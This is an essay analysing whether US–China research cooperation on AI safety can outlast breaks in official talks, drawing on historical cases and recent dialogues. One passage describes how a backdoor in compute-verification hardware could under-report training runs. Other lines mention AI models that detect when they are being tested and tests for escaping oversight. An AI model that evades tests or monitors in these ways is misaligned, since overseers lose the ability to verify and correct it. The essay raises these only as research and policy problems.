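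The two countries shared this risk as much as any in the field, since both would suffer if a terrorist stole enough plutonium for a bomb. But in May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads. It warned that visits and conferences gave China opportunities to target American weapons scientists. The exchanges ended, and the laboratories have never resumed them on that scale.

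The Cox Report was only one cause. Earlier that month American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing had suspended arms control talks in response. The exchanges also lacked private money, so they do not meet Li's first premise, and they fit his second poorly. Still, later history suggests that the choice of institution mattered more than the subject. In 2011 the US Department of Energy agreed with the China Atomic Energy Authority, a civilian body, to set up a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. The centre worked on much the same problem, guarding nuclear material, but did not depend on contacts between weapons designers.

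Li argues that the danger from AI systems is more widely shared as Chinese models catch up with American ones. An AI system that fails in San Francisco could harm people in Shanghai, and two countries with similar systems will face similar faults. Li's argument is reasonable, but a narrow lead can also make the leader more careful about what it gives away. Bucknall and colleagues note that a state ahead in AI may refuse to cooperate because its rival would gain more. The AI dialogues have mostly avoided that problem by working on definitions and published research. If their members began to compare unpublished tests of how well a model can help design a biological weapon, their work would resemble that of the 1990s laboratories more than that of the seismologists.

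### Whether an official body makes researchers redundant

Li's third premise leads to a prediction he does not discuss. If researchers keep working together because no official body does the job, their cooperation should weaken once such a body exists.

Cooperation between the American and Soviet seismologists did not weaken after 1986. The NRDC had always said it was willing to hand its project to the American government. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which would have continued the work officially. The White House rejected the proposal, although its officials complained that same year that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In April 1988 the Geological Survey joined a consortium of American universities and the Soviet Academy in a larger programme of about 20 planned stations. Official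 involvement gave the seismologists more to do together, because they were needed to install the stations and interpret the data.

Climate science has a longer record of such cooperation. Chinese and American scientists have written the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) together since governments set it up in 1988 to review the evidence. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American government scientists from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, and in January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave the panel. Meanwhile, American universities had formed an alliance to nominate authors themselves, and the panel included Americans among the authors it chose in August 2025. The universities' role resembles the American Academy's at IIASA, except that they nominate scientists rather than pay a country's dues.

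These cases suggest that an official body can give researchers a reason to keep working together. They also weaken Li's comparison between AI and climate, because climate research had an official body and its scientific ties survived.

#### The United Nations panel on AI

AI now has an official scientific body too, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The American members are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Yoshua Bengio is also a member.

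The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, including Kumar and Palmer, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. Kumar and Palmer were still able to join because the panel's members do not represent their governments.

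The panel's main task is to write an annual report that summarises existing research without recommending policies. The General Assembly asked for the first report in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. Li's claim that nobody had built a mature international body to assess AI risks was defensible when he made it, although the *International AI Safety Report* had already provided much of that assessment for a year.

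The panel is unlikely to replace the unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, the main subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. It reviews research but does not carry out any, and an international committee of 40 people has little time to discuss how two countries define "loss of control" differently. The panel could make the general consensus statements less necessary, since a UN report with a fixed timetable may attract more attention than another statement signed by many of the same scientists.

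### Personal networks and the climate comparison

Li supports his fourth premise with a list of careers that began at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that started in Oxford. Helen Toner went from there to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Allan Dafoe to Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung to OpenAI and then the UK's AI Security Institute. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, and Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing.

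Of these five people, only Tse went on to run an organisation in China. The others connect British and American institutions, which were never in danger of losing touch with each other. A network can maintain contact between China and the United States after one channel closes only if several of its links connect the two countries. Concordia AI's prominence in so many joint projects may therefore be a weakness as well as a strength. Older Chinese scholars such as Xue Lan and Andrew Yao have their own American contacts, which support Li's argument better than the Oxford alumni do.

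In 1986 Cochran reached Moscow through other scientists after an approach through the Soviet embassy failed. In January he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, asking them to let scientists monitor the test sites, and took them to a young diplomat at the embassy in Washington. The diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing, and that ended the plan. Cochran knew no Soviet scientists, so he telephoned the director of the Federation of American Scientists, who invited him to a meeting with a Soviet delegation in Virginia. There he spoke to Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who was about to see Velikhov in Moscow. Velikhov agreed to hold the workshop, and Cochran had his agreement four months after he met the diplomat.

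None of this would have worked without Velikhov's access to Gorbachev. *The paradox of state strength*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, argues that international networks of disarmament supporters had considerable influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s. It describes these supporters as freer to promote their ideas but less effective once the Soviet system became more open after 1989. A network that depends on one well-placed patron is strong only while he keeps his position. IIASA had the same problem after Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier and Gvishiani's father-in-law, died in 1980.

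#### Did climate cooperation shrink after 2017?

Li contrasts AI research with climate cooperation, which he says depended on leaders' support and "contracted sharply" when Trump withdrew it in his first term. His two examples of such support are the joint declarations by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping and the channel between John Kerry and the Chinese climate envoy Xie Zhenhua.

His account of the official talks is mostly right. Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets in November 2014 and joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016. On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement, and high-level climate talks largely stopped. But Kerry and Xie did not become counterparts as climate envoys until 2021, under Biden, so their channel cannot have closed in Trump's first term. A better example of the channel's dependence on politics is August 2022,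 when Beijing suspended the climate talks in a dispute over Taiwan. The two governments resumed them that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali.

The research held up better than the diplomacy. In 2009 the two countries founded the US–China Clean Energy Research Center, with a planned budget of at least $150 million over five years from governments and industry. Its second phase began in 2016, and its teams kept working after Trump took office, although the governments did not extend it to a third phase. A group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that has studied Chinese energy use since 1988 also continued its work.

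Other Americans took over part of the diplomacy. Jerry Brown, the governor of California, met Xi in Beijing five days after Trump's announcement and signed an agreement on clean technology with the Chinese science ministry. In 2019 Brown helped found the California-China Climate Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, which partnered with a climate institute at Tsinghua that Xie then headed. When Biden made Kerry his climate envoy, Beijing brought Xie back from Tsinghua to deal with him. So the research institutes had kept an experienced negotiator in contact with Americans until the governments needed him again. This is the best support for Li's fourth premise in any of these cases.

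Li's comparison fails because he sets official talks on climate against unofficial research on AI. In both fields, official talks stopped when the American government lost interest, but research continued. The difference he describes is therefore between two kinds of cooperation, which supports his broader distinction between research and policy but gives him no reason to think that AI is a special case.

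### The conditions that the cases support

| Case | Who paid after the official break | The other government | Sensitive information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA, from 1982 | Private American donors, for about half the dues | Moscow kept paying | The institute did no secret research, though Washington suspected spying | American membership survived until public money returned |
| Test-site monitoring, from 1986 | American foundations and individuals | Moscow approved the work and supplied staff | The partners agreed not to record Soviet tests | Continued, and a larger programme began in 1988 |
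| Weapons laboratory exchanges, to 1999 | Nobody | Beijing had suspended arms control talks | The participants worked at laboratories full of nuclear secrets | Ended |
| Climate research, from 2017 | Universities, foundations and California, with some federal money | Beijing supported it | Little | Continued with less federal backing |
| AI governance dialogues, from 2025 | Mostly foundations | Beijing allowed them | Little so far | Continued |

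The cases support a narrower argument than Li's. Research ties have outlasted official ones where four conditions held:

- The government that withdrew stopped paying or talking, but did not forbid the work.
- The other government still wanted the contact.
- Another organisation and at least part of the money were ready in time.
- The partners could leave out the most sensitive information and still have something worth doing.

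Personal networks helped people such as Maechling, Gvishiani and Velikhov meet these conditions, but networks could do little if both governments were hostile. The absence of an official body does not seem to be one of the conditions.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the International Dialogues on AI Safety both met all four conditions in 2025, even though the latter's statements call for more regulation than Washington wanted. An exchange of testing methods between the two governments would meet hardly any of them, because it would need officials, public money and perhaps secret results. If the two countries want such an exchange to survive a change of policy, they could assign part of it to universities from the start.

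These conditions still deserve some caution because the cases are not a fair sample. IIASA and the seismic project are famous partly because they survived. McDonald, Cochran and von Hippel were also writing about institutions and projects they had belonged to. People rarely write histories of workshops that lost their only donor or exchanges that ended when one professor retired. The known failures were mostly dramatic, such as the laboratory exchanges, so there is little evidence about ties that faded without anyone closing them.

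A fairer test would start with every dialogue active on a given date, before anyone knew which would last. For example, a researcher could take the eight dialogues that Concordia AI counted in 2024 and check how many met again by the end of 2026, who paid for them, and why the others stopped.

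## Which AI safety research rivals can share, and at what risk

Rivals can withhold their most sensitive information more easily in some research subjects than in others. Universities already check the identity of foreign partners and consult export control lists, but these checks take little account of how the technology works. In a paper, Bucknall and colleagues examined which parts of technical AI safety rivals could study together at an acceptable risk. The 22 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, rated four areas of research against four risks.

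### The four risks

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Some safety methods have capability externalities, meaning that they make AI systems more capable as a by-product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a better product.
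- **Advancing the rival in particular.** A country that leads in AI loses part of its lead if its partner learns more from the work than it does.
- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate how much damage hackers could do with AI, researchers may need to know how a country's networks work and where they are weak.
- **Giving the partner an opening to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

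A method that improved every lab's models equally would advance AI without changing the gap between the two countries. If a Chinese partner learned a method that American companies already used, the gap would shrink even though the best models had not improved.

### How the four areas compare

Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols and best practices are written procedures, including companies' safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is the hardware and software researchers need for safety work, such as testing programs or a shared computing cluster. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

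| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: researchers confirm claims about a system and rarely improve it | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to facts they both know | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may require secret knowledge of hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor, but open development helps others find it |
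| Protocols and best practices | Minimal: partners write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can keep to what both sides know | Minimal: they can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes use standards for their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help people build stronger models | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools for this, but its partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe their existing national facilities | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or tamper with the system |
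| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: testers look for ways to get the most out of a model, but developers already work much harder at this | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: tests for weapons and cyberattacks draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a partner with access to a model could abuse it, but probably not unnoticed |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier to share because partners can mostly work with what they already know. For example, an evaluation to find out what data a developer trained its model on might tell a rival something new, whereas successfully verifying the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset only confirms that claim. They compare such verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution.

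The ratings are judgements, and the paper gives no criteria for telling "minimal" from "moderate". All the co-authors work at Western institutions, and Chinese researchers might worry more about, for example, American control of chip design. One of the two lead authors, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. The paper also doesn't assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a low-risk area is not necessarily the best choice.

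Each rating also covers topics with very different risks, so the choice of topic within an area may matter more than the choice of area. Researchers can test whether a model produces biased text without revealing national secrets, and the paper finds little risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor AI models.

### Verifying computing power together

Suppose the two countries agreed to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. An inspector could estimate the operations in a training run, C, as

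C = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p is each chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice and t is the running time. With 30,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

The inspector would need a way to check these numbers without seeing the developer's code or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a device that would act as a trusted third party between states. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such devices could also verify how much data the developer used and how large the model is. If these chips were scarce, the two countries could reserve them for trusted tests on finished models.

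Counting operations doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. But American engineers might have to reveal details of their chips to design the device, and China wants to catch up in chips. A device that worked independently of the chip's design would reduce this problem. An inspection would also reveal the amount of computing power, which a company may prefer to keep secret. The low risk rating therefore fits joint research on the method better than its later use in inspections.

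A backdoor could defeat the arrangement. If engineers from one country wrote part of the device's software, they could include a secret command to ignore a third of the chips. The device would then report about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and that country could exceed the threshold while appearing to comply.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Engineers from the United States, China and other countries could then inspect every line of code.

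But publishing a design does not prove that a factory built the chip to match it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a different method, in which inspectors repeat parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia or the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, had tampered with the chips. Some processors have fully open designs, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. Building a data centre that both countries trust might take years of joint work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for more research, pilot projects and attempts to break the verification systems before states rely on them.

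These delays are a reason to start the research early. Scientists can work on the method before their governments agree on any limit, as they did with the seismic stations of the 1980s.

### Testing models for biological and cyber risk together

Suppose the American testing centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly tested whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. They would first have to choose the tasks, and each side's choices would suggest which steps its experts consider hardest. The marking scheme would contain correct answers, some of them dangerous in themselves. A list of the tasks the model did well would show an attacker what to use it for.

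The testers would also need to get the best performance out of the model, since a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look safe. The techniques for this can improve ordinary products too. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build a model that has it. For cyberattacks, a realistic test might have to imitate a country's real networks.

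Partners can give information away even without running a test. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a think-tank brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how this could happen in an unofficial dialogue. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, the others may conclude that the models are close to having it. They may draw a similar conclusion if the company suddenly tightens its safety measures, or if one delegation talks mostly about cyberattacks. These guesses could influence what a government does even if they are wrong.

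Partners can reduce the risk of exposing sensitive information by developing methods on harmless topics. Early experiments suggest that secure computing environments can also keep test questions private. Guest and Williams favour sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system escape human oversight. These tests require no knowledge of weapons.

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about joint evaluations in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*. Citing the four-risk paper, they list certain risk evaluations among the areas where rivals can cooperate for mutual benefit, and they compare such work to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. The four-risk paper does not rule out joint evaluations, but it rates them as harder than verification or protocols. The aircraft comparison works for reliability tests but is weaker for biology, where a detailed account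 of what a model can do could help someone make a weapon.

### Common ground in the two countries' documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects the two countries already understand in similar ways. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from 2023 or later, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical papers about particular models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

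Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them separately graded the overlap on each subject, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the material pointed to different views or priorities.

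| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together officials, companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
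| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries' documents overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, but they approached the subject differently. Both mentioned chemical weapons. The American documents addressed how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, treated hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard and then removed the reference. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), citing the study, reports that American developers define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese developers acknowledge the practice but have not adopted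 it systematically.

Most of the study's American passages (161 of 189) came from the executive branch. Many of those were from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked after the team finished its analysis. The team also did not calculate how consistently different researchers would classify the same passage. Chinese policy has changed too. TC260's second safety framework covers weapons and loss of control, so the two countries' concerns about dangerous capabilities are probably closer now than the grade of "moderate" suggests.

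Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that common ground does not show where talks would do the most good. They recommend that standards bodies discuss the reliability and robustness of commercial products. Both countries worry about these properties, and testing for them need not reveal military secrets. They suggest that unofficial dialogues cover thresholds for computing power and the use of AI to test other AI systems. They want the two governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. It is sensible for governments to discuss these last two topics, because only they can decide which of their secrets to reveal.

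### How narrow should the official talks be?

In a July 2026 essay for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for a narrow official dialogue in which experts from government agencies would meet regularly to share their methods, without bargaining over concessions. The agenda would begin with three dangers: cyberattacks; biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find.

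The essay excludes chip export controls and Chinese access to the best American models. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Under the essay's proposal, experts could discuss how to secure open models, but Washington would not press China to restrict them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the American government encourages open models.

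MacCarthy and Schonander reject two plans that are more ambitious than their own. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two sides have built some trust. Until then, each country would adopt safety measures because it found them useful, regardless of what the other did.

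China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that speakers at a Brookings event in October mostly agreed. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited and partly public information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to test models that recognise when they are being tested, and how to build secure environments to contain them. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

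Camp and Bachman (2025) had divided the work differently in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They proposed official talks on military AI and more technical experts in the unofficial dialogues. In November, Bessent added testing methods to the official agenda, bringing it closer to the Brookings proposal.

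Participants in a dialogue without bargaining avoid disputes over concessions but can still reveal secrets. Testing reveals the most when it covers cyberattacks and weapons, two of the three dangers on the Brookings list. Sheehan's topics are a better place to start because both countries need reliable tests and can develop many of them on public models. Chan's proposal to discuss only public incidents is safer still, but officials may learn little that they could not have read.

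### What the sceptics fear, and how far behind China is

Sceptics argue that a country cannot share safety research without helping its rival build better AI. Guest and Williams, who support dialogues, take this objection seriously. RLHF lets developers steer a model more precisely, so it also makes a military or hacking system more useful to its owner. Research on how models work internally, often done for safety, seems to have helped engineers build models that handle longer texts.

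The four-risk ratings do not address this objection because none of the four areas covers methods for training models to behave well. Guest and Williams suggest some safety methods that would do less to advance AI capabilities as a side effect. One is preventing failures when many AI systems interact, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash". Others are detecting unusual behaviour and discouraging systems from seeking power. But they concede that much technical safety knowledge would help a rival at least a little.

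Sceptics also argue that sharing research favours whichever country is behind. If both countries shared everything they knew about testing for dangerous capabilities, China would probably gain more, because American companies have done more of this testing.

Much of this knowledge is already public, however. Researchers have published both RLHF and the "step by step" technique, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Tencent had cited American model evaluations in a white paper. American law generally lets scientists discuss published work with Chinese colleagues, and a dialogue limited to such work gives away very little. The objection is much stronger for unpublished techniques and for faults in models that companies have not released, although sharing this information would make many discussions more productive.

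CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is only one measure of the gap between the two countries. Others compare open-weight models with closed ones, a rough proxy for that gap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. In October, it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*).

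The choice of tests explains some of the variation. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that put the top Chinese models only about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The difference between public and private results is one reason for caution about that figure. Another is that a small difference in scores can represent several months of work.

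Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. K3's release is consistent with Amodei's estimate, given how far the model trailed in the American and British cyber tests.

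If the American lead in AI is short, China has less to gain from American safety research, because its companies would soon reach the same capabilities anyway. But each month of a short lead is also more valuable to the United States. A method that saved Chinese developers two months would close a quarter of an eight-month gap, but only a twelfth of a two-year one. Sceptics therefore have a good case for keeping unpublished performance techniques and weapons tests out of joint projects.

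Their case is weaker for safeguards on open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser by analyzing security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals anywhere can download a model like this, and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues think the safeguard hardest to remove after release is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. If American researchers helped Chinese developers filter this data well, they would also protect Americans, even if the Chinese models became slightly better products.

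## How far unofficial research changes policy, and what it cannot do

A joint study of how to filter dangerous material out of training data protects people only once a developer uses the method or a government requires it. Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas or findings from unofficial work into official policy. Starting in the 1970s, Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, tried to achieve transfer through private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians. He chose people who held no office but could influence those who did, and hoped they would carry what they learned into politics at home. Several of them later took part in the official negotiations of the early 1990s.

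In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas described a broader form of this influence in the journal *International Organization*. It comes from epistemic communities, networks of experts whose shared findings guide governments. Members share values and agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what policy should achieve. Governments listen to these experts when unsure of their own interests. His best-known case is the 1975 plan adopted by Mediterranean countries to reduce pollution of the sea. Algeria at first suspected that the plan would hold back its industry, but came to support it after environmental scientists gained influence inside its government. Haas thought the experts mattered mainly because their posts and advisory roles let them press for measures year after year.

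American and Chinese AI experts only partly fit his description. They want to keep AI from causing a war or a catastrophe, but they disagree about the technology. At a webinar in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general). His colleague Xiao Qian said some Chinese scientists strongly believed they would. The Mediterranean scientists could settle many disputes by measuring pollutants in seawater, but AI experts have no measurement as authoritative, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

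Governments seldom credit outsiders, so people who claim influence usually have to infer it. A claim that an idea passed from unofficial exchanges into policy is credible if the same people, or people in regular contact with each other, attended both the unofficial and the official meetings. The idea should also have appeared in the unofficial work first, and the official text should repeat wording or details that officials were unlikely to have found elsewhere. Above all, no other explanation should account for the policy equally well, because experts and officials read the same news and can reach the same idea independently.

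### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Many people credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with preparing the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for them, and a commentary in China-US Focus says much the same of unofficial dialogues in general. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, told the January 2025 webinar that both teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. He was proud that Biden and Xi had since endorsed the principle in Lima. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

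Forrest is almost certainly wrong about the glossary, which the teams published at the end of August 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate. So the governments must have been working on it by about the autumn of 2023, before the glossary was published.

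There is little evidence on whether people carried ideas from the unofficial dialogue into government. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council chaired the Geneva meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Chhabra had been a fellow at Brookings before he joined the White House in 2021, but that does not show that he took part in the dialogue. On the Chinese side, Fu Ying, who agreed to start the dialogue in 2019, had been a vice minister in Yang's ministry. Each team therefore had a possible link to its government, but nobody has published what was passed on. Kahl moved from the Pentagon to the dialogue, so he could tell the Chinese team what Washington wanted at least as easily as he could bring ideas back.

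The dialogue came before the Geneva meeting, but if its members prepared the delegations, they did it badly. Ryan Hass, who helps to run the dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' July 2026 podcast, because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. But China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparation by both countries. The subjects of the dialogue and the meeting did not match well either. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Geneva as focused on military uses of AI, the dialogue's speciality, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account lists the risks of the technology and its global governance.

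A more believable claim is that unofficial talks helped to put AI on the presidents' agenda in San Francisco in November 2023, where they agreed to hold the Geneva meeting. A former senior American official who took part in another Track 2 series, and who asked not to be named, makes this claim in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The participant thought that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results without Track 2 talks, which had made officials comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. The American members of this series met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand in May 2024 and arranged to meet them again afterwards, and former officials could also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

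This is better evidence of contact with the American government than anything public about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, although it comes from an anonymous source praising their own work. The presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI, because ChatGPT had been available for a year and both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit.

#### What moved Beijing

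The wording of the nuclear statement suggests that the dialogue influenced it, but does not prove it. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings that the two teams wanted humans to "maintain control over" the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and to take responsibility for it. At Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is closer to the dialogue's wording than to the American government's broader pledge of 2022, which was to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. But negotiators would have arrived at similar words if they had cut the American pledge down to the part Beijing would accept.

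The US government did not need persuading to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China. Before the San Francisco summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said the White House wanted such talks (Breaking Defense, 2023). In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the pledges that the United States, Britain and France had made (The Japan Times, 2024). *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes the AI scholar Paul Scharre as saying that China's military had made no such pledge. China first made the statement in Lima (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

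So the dialogue could only have made a difference by changing minds in Beijing. That was hard. Sullivan writes that there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government. By his account, Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and agreement would expose a difference with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Years of private discussion may have convinced some Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trap, and they may have told their government so. But the three Chinese panellists at the January 2025 webinar did not claim this, and Sullivan does not mention it, though he has his own reasons to credit official negotiators.

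More than a year of official pressure is enough to explain the statement, though the dialogue may have made it easier for Beijing to agree. The dialogue has also drawn ideas from governments. Xiao told the webinar that the five nuclear powers' joint glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged the two teams to write theirs. In November 2025 the teams used the Lima statement as the starting point for a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

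### Non-state actors and the Beijing summit

The teams' work on non-state actors came shortly before a very similar official announcement. At their 13th meeting, in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, the teams worked through a scenario in which non-state actors threatened national security, according to Tsinghua CISS. Brookings published the essays by Kyle Chan and his three respondents no later than 8 May 2026, when MacCarthy and Schonander cited them. American Treasury officials, who were then preparing for Trump's visit to Beijing the following week, indicated that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to a written interview by Hass and Chan. During the summit, Bessent said the talks would develop best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

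The resemblance is weaker than it looks. "Non-state actors" has been a standard phrase in security policy for decades, and the UN Security Council used it in a 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. Bessent and Chan were also addressing different problems. Bessent wanted to stop dangerous people from obtaining the most powerful models. Chan notes that anyone can already use very capable models for a few hundred dollars, so he asks what the models should refuse to do and how the two countries could share information about people who misuse them. If Treasury officials had taken their agenda from his essay, Bessent would probably have talked about refusals or information sharing.

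Chan also proposed emergency hotlines, and the governments agreed on an incident channel that September, but officials could have thought of this without Chan's essay. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008.

No public account shows that a Treasury official took part in the dialogue or that any of its members was on Bessent's staff. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and David Edelman served under Obama, which probably did not help them with the Trump administration.

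#### The alarm over Mythos

Bessent had his own reason to worry about non-state actors, since protecting the financial system is part of the Treasury's work. He had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and had urged the financial sector to prepare (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Lawder's Reuters report on the summit linked the talks to the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed. MacCarthy and Schonander praised the Brookings essays but gave the release of Mythos as the reason to reopen official talks.

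This explanation accounts for the subject and the timing, while the essays account only for the subject. This explanation also accounts for Bessent's emphasis on access, because Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected users and the immediate question was who else would get a model like it.

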